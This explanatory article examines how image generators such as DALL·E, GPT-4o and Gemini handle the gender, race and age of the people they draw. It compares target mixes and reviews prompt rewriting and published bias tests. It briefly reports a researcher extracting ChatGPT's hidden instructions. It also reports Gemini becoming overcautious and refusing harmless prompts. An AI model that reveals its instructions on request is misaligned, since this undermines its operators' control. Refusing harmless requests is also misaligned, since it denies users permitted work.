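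Most of these methods have been tested only on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Distribution guidance and SelfDebias depend on the U-Net, which newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have replaced with a transformer. CO-ALIGN would need a new way of building its graphs for these models. EquiSteer worked on SANA, which is a transformer but still has the separate cross-attention layers that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 lack. Shen and colleagues' loss needs only finished pictures and a way to pass corrections back through the network, so it should carry over most easily, though larger models would require more computation. All the methods require access to a model's weights or internal calculations, so outsiders cannot apply them to a commercial generator whose developer keeps these private.

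## Which mix of people should a generator show, and what have companies tried?

A debiasing method needs a target mix of people, which someone has to choose. The developer of a commercial generator makes that choice, even by doing nothing, because users then get whatever mix the model learned. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, so a small change in the default can affect millions of images.

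A developer could aim for equal shares of each group, copy the real-world mix, work out the mix from the context, or ask the user. These options lead to very different pictures for the three prompts below.

| Prompt | Equal shares | Real-world mix | Mix implied by the context | Asking the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a nurse" | Half men, with every racial group equally common | Mostly women, with a racial mix that depends on the country | Nurses like those where the user lives | Helpful, because the prompt leaves everything open |
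| "a CEO in Japan" | Half women, and mostly people who don't look Japanese | Nearly all Japanese men | Japanese people, with gender still open | Helpful for gender and age |
| "a German soldier in 1943" | Half women, and mostly people who aren't White | Nearly all White men | Nearly all White men | Pointless, because the prompt already gives the answer |

### Equal shares

A developer who aims to show groups in equal shares doesn't need statistics on who works as a nurse or CEO, and doesn't copy the effects of past discrimination. If employers kept women out of top jobs for decades, a generator that matches the resulting workforce presents an unfair outcome as normal. The choice may also influence viewers. In experiments by AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, people who saw more varied pictures gave lower estimates of how many workers in a job were men.

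That result also supports the objection that someone who learned about nursing from pictures that were half men would think the profession much more balanced than it is. In the survey described earlier, people generally preferred realistic proportions to idealised ones.

The mix that equal shares produce also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025, uses seven racial categories. Three of them are East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian, so equal shares would make 43% of the people Asian. Merging those three would reduce the figure to 20%.

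Showing groups in equal shares would produce historically false pictures for a prompt such as "a German soldier in 1943". Supporters can reply that they only want equal shares for prompts that leave the person's gender, race or age open. This is a good reply, but the developer then needs a reliable way to recognise such prompts.

### The real-world mix

A realistic mix is accurate, and anyone can check it against published statistics. But the developer has to decide which statistics to use. Statistics for "a nurse" could cover the user's country or the whole world, and they go out of date as the profession changes.

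The developer also has to choose whether pictures of a job should match the people who do it or the population as a whole. When OpenAI first tried to correct the skew in DALL·E 2, it aimed for the diversity of the world's population and gave "firefighter" as an example of a prompt it would change. About half of the world's people are women, but most firefighters are men, so pictures that matched the world's population would show a much larger share of women than real fire crews have.

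A model that copies the workforce will also often leave minorities out of small sets of pictures. If 10% of nurses are men and a realistic model draws them at that rate, a user who generates five pictures will get only women 59% of the time (0.9⁵), the same result as from a model that never draws men. For "a CEO in Japan", a realistic model would hardly ever show a woman unless the user asked for one.

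### The mix that the context implies

Baum and Villasenor argue that maximum diversity is not always appropriate. For example, they say images of "a street scene in Reykjavik" and "a street scene in Tokyo" should show the ethnic mix typical of each city. The same reasoning works well for the German soldier, whose image should reflect the typical makeup of the German army. That army formed some units largely from Indian and Central Asian prisoners of war, but a user who wants an image of one of those units can ask for it in the prompt.

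A prompt's context often determines only some of the traits to show. "A CEO in Japan" suggests that the person is Japanese but doesn't specify gender. If the program chooses the gender using statistics about Japanese companies, it is again copying the makeup of the workforce.

The prompt "a nurse" gives no context, so the program would have to use something it knows about the user. OpenAI has said that it eventually wants pictures from such prompts to reflect the user's location. That would probably suit someone making a poster for a local clinic, but not a teacher in Norway preparing a lesson about Nigeria. People from minorities would also mostly see pictures of their country's majority. Programs can infer too much from such information, too, as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did when it drew almost only White faces for prompts in German.

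### Asking the user

The user is often the only one who knows what a picture is for. OpenAI has moved towards giving users more control, and Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour there, wrote in 2025 that employees of AI labs should not decide what people may create. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had blocked requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian", but came to think that refusing them implied there was something offensive about looking Asian.

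But few people want to answer questions about gender, race and age before every picture. When software requests thousands of images automatically, there may be nobody to ask. The developer still has to choose a default for when nobody answers.

These approaches work better together. A generator could follow the prompt first, then the context, and use a default mix only for what those leave open. "A German soldier in 1943" would need almost no default, "a CEO in Japan" would need one for gender and age, and "a nurse" would need one for gender, race and age. People would still disagree about whether the default should match the real workforce or show each group equally to convey that any of them could do the job.

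### Adding words to prompts

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI began to correct DALL·E 2's output when a prompt described a person without stating race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This figure doesn't show the new mix of people, and the share of users who said so could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%.

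OpenAI described the technique only as working "at the system level". Users soon noticed that some pictures contained words they had not typed, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. These words suggested that OpenAI was secretly adding demographic terms to prompts.

Adding words is a cheap way to change the mix, and it doesn't require any new training. If the program adds group g to the prompt with probability r(g), the share of women becomes

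share of women = Σ r(g) · P(woman | prompt + g)

Suppose the program adds "female" to half the prompts and "male" to the other half, and the model draws the requested gender 98% of the time. Then 50% of the people drawn will be women (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02), whatever the model's original skew, as with EquiSteer's random choices. But this method also overrides defaults that were right. If the program gave seven ancestries equal probability and the model followed them every time, it would draw six out of seven German soldiers in 1943 as non-White.

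In 2023, OpenAI used the language model behind ChatGPT to rewrite prompts for DALL·E 3. Early users' pictures had shown mostly White, young and female people, so the company changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe a wider range of people. OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines, though the scores are only meaningful relative to one another. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0, while adding a second rewriting step with a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched the less effective version, which scored 64.0, because the extra step would have made the system slower and more complex.

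The instructions seem to have changed within months. In December 2023, the researcher Derek Leben got ChatGPT to output instructions to specify gender and ancestry, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises an account by Leben and Vincent Conitzer, who reported that the rule disappeared the next month. If the extracted text was accurate, OpenAI had moved from trying to match the world's population to giving ancestries equal shares, and then dropped that rule too.

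Tests by Baum and Villasenor in March and April 2024 found that the correction was inconsistent. DALL·E 3 expanded "a group of rich people" into a prompt that began with "a diverse group", and just under half of the 20 pictures showed some diversity. For "rich people", the expanded prompt didn't mention diversity, and nearly everyone in the pictures looked White. The expanded prompts for "a successful person" described a tailored suit and a view of the city but not gender, race or age, so the image model defaulted to a young White man.

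This pattern fits OpenAI's stated policy, which was to show more diverse *groups* when the user had not said who was in them. Such a policy can vary the people within each group picture without correcting a skew across many pictures that each show one person.

#### Side effects of rewriting

Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to non-human things. Added words can also affect the wrong person. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman plays the violin next to a man with a guitar. Describing the man as Asian made the woman look Asian too, but describing him as African did not change her.

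Popular AI collected complaints from users. One developer asked for a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. Another user found that characters in a storyboard changed ethnicity from one picture to the next. These anecdotes don't show how often such changes happened.

The article also cites an experiment with 1,891 participants, some of whom tried to reproduce a given picture. Automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on that task by 58%. The experiment tested rewriting in general, not demographic terms, but it supports the complaint that rewriting hinders users who already know what picture they want.

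### Gemini's historical pictures

In early February 2024, Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate pictures of people, using an image model called Imagen 2. Within weeks, users were sharing its pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the generation of people on 22 February. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the fault on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and acknowledged that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

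Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes two causes that Google gave. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Google said Gemini should closely follow prompts such as "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog", according to 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’*.

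Meta made the same mistake as Google. Baum and Villasenor note that its Imagine tool depicted the US Founding Fathers as racially diverse.

### Telling neutral prompts from specific ones

Google applied a correction meant for neutral prompts, such as "a teacher", to prompts that already indicated who should appear. A prompt can state race directly, as in "a Black teacher", or imply it, as in "a German soldier in 1943". A program that searches for words such as "Black" or "male" would leave the prompt about the Black teacher alone but would still change the one about the soldier.

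A generator's output alone doesn't show which skews to correct. A generator might draw 99% men for "a sheriff" and 99% White people for "a German soldier in 1943". The first skew is a stereotype that a developer may want to correct and the second is roughly accurate, but telling them apart takes knowledge of the world. Language models contain a lot of that knowledge, so using one to assess each prompt before changing it should work better than a fixed rule. It can still make mistakes if developers instruct it to add diversity without mentioning exceptions.

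Overcorrection is also easier to notice than undercorrection, so companies may prefer to correct too little. One picture of an Asian woman in a German uniform from 1943 is enough to embarrass a company, whereas a picture of a White man as a CEO looks normal on its own.

### OpenAI's published tests

In March 2025, OpenAI tested for both kinds of mistake when it replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. An automatic system labelled the people in pictures made from neutral prompts, which asked for individuals, such as "a doctor", or groups, such as "three construction workers".

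| Share of people | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |

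OpenAI concluded that the new generator was less biased than DALL·E 3 on every measure. The racial mix became more varied, but Black people accounted for most of the gain. The combined share of the three Asian categories fell from 7% to 4% among individuals and from 13% to 7% in groups, although more than half of the world's people live in East, South and Southeast Asia. OpenAI summarized this test with entropy, which doesn't show which groups' shares fell. The company published no results for age.

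The gender results obscure sharp differences between prompts. OpenAI reported an entropy of 0.27 for individuals, where 0 means only one gender and 1 means an even split. If every prompt had produced 79% men, the entropy would have been about 0.7. Assuming OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts, the figure could be this low only if some prompts produced mostly women while most produced nearly all men.

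OpenAI also measured the share of prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 attempts. For individuals, the share rose from 35% to 46%, so more than half of the prompts still showed the same gender all 20 times. This is a lenient test, because a prompt passes if it produces 19 men and one woman. A prompt that produced only 5% women would pass 64% of the time.

The 86% figure for men in DALL·E 3's pictures helps to explain why independent audits of the model disagree. It is close to the 87% that Leppälampi and colleagues found through ChatGPT, but far from the 48% that Cordero and colleagues found through the API. It may not be comparable with OpenAI's 2023 statement that DALL·E 3 showed mostly women by default, because that statement described the model without the correction and drew on pictures that early users had requested.

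To test for mistakes like Gemini's, OpenAI used prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expected no variation. The people shown matched expectations 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with the new generator. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the Gemini episode had inspired this test. A model that drew only White men would score perfectly on the Founding Fathers prompt, so a high score is easy to get unless the model is also tested on neutral prompts. Another prompt was "A stereotypical Indian person", which rewards the model for drawing a stereotype on request.

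At OpenAI's current scale of 4 billion images a week, a 97% score still allows many mistakes. If one in every 1,000 of those images showed a specific historical group, a 3% error rate would produce 120,000 wrong images a week.

OpenAI wrote that its figures did not imply a single correct balance of gender or race. If users specify who should appear, the generator should follow the request, even when the result is historically inaccurate. A request for a Black Founding Father should produce one, while "the founding fathers" alone should produce White men. This rule is sensible for specific prompts, but it doesn't set a target mix of people for a prompt like "a nurse", which leaves gender and race open.

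OpenAI's more recent system cards give no results for gender, race or age. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, report how often the system produces forbidden content when testers try to provoke it. A model that drew every doctor as a White man could get a perfect score on these tests. In the September tests, which covered categories including hate, violence and sexual content, about 1% of attempts produced a forbidden picture with each of the two new models.

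In January 2026, Balestrio found that 97% of the people drawn by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 looked White, compared with 67% in OpenAI's own test of the earlier generator. The audits used different prompts and labelling methods, which may account for much of the gap, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether the gains of 2025 lasted. OpenAI could find out by running its 2025 test again on its current models.
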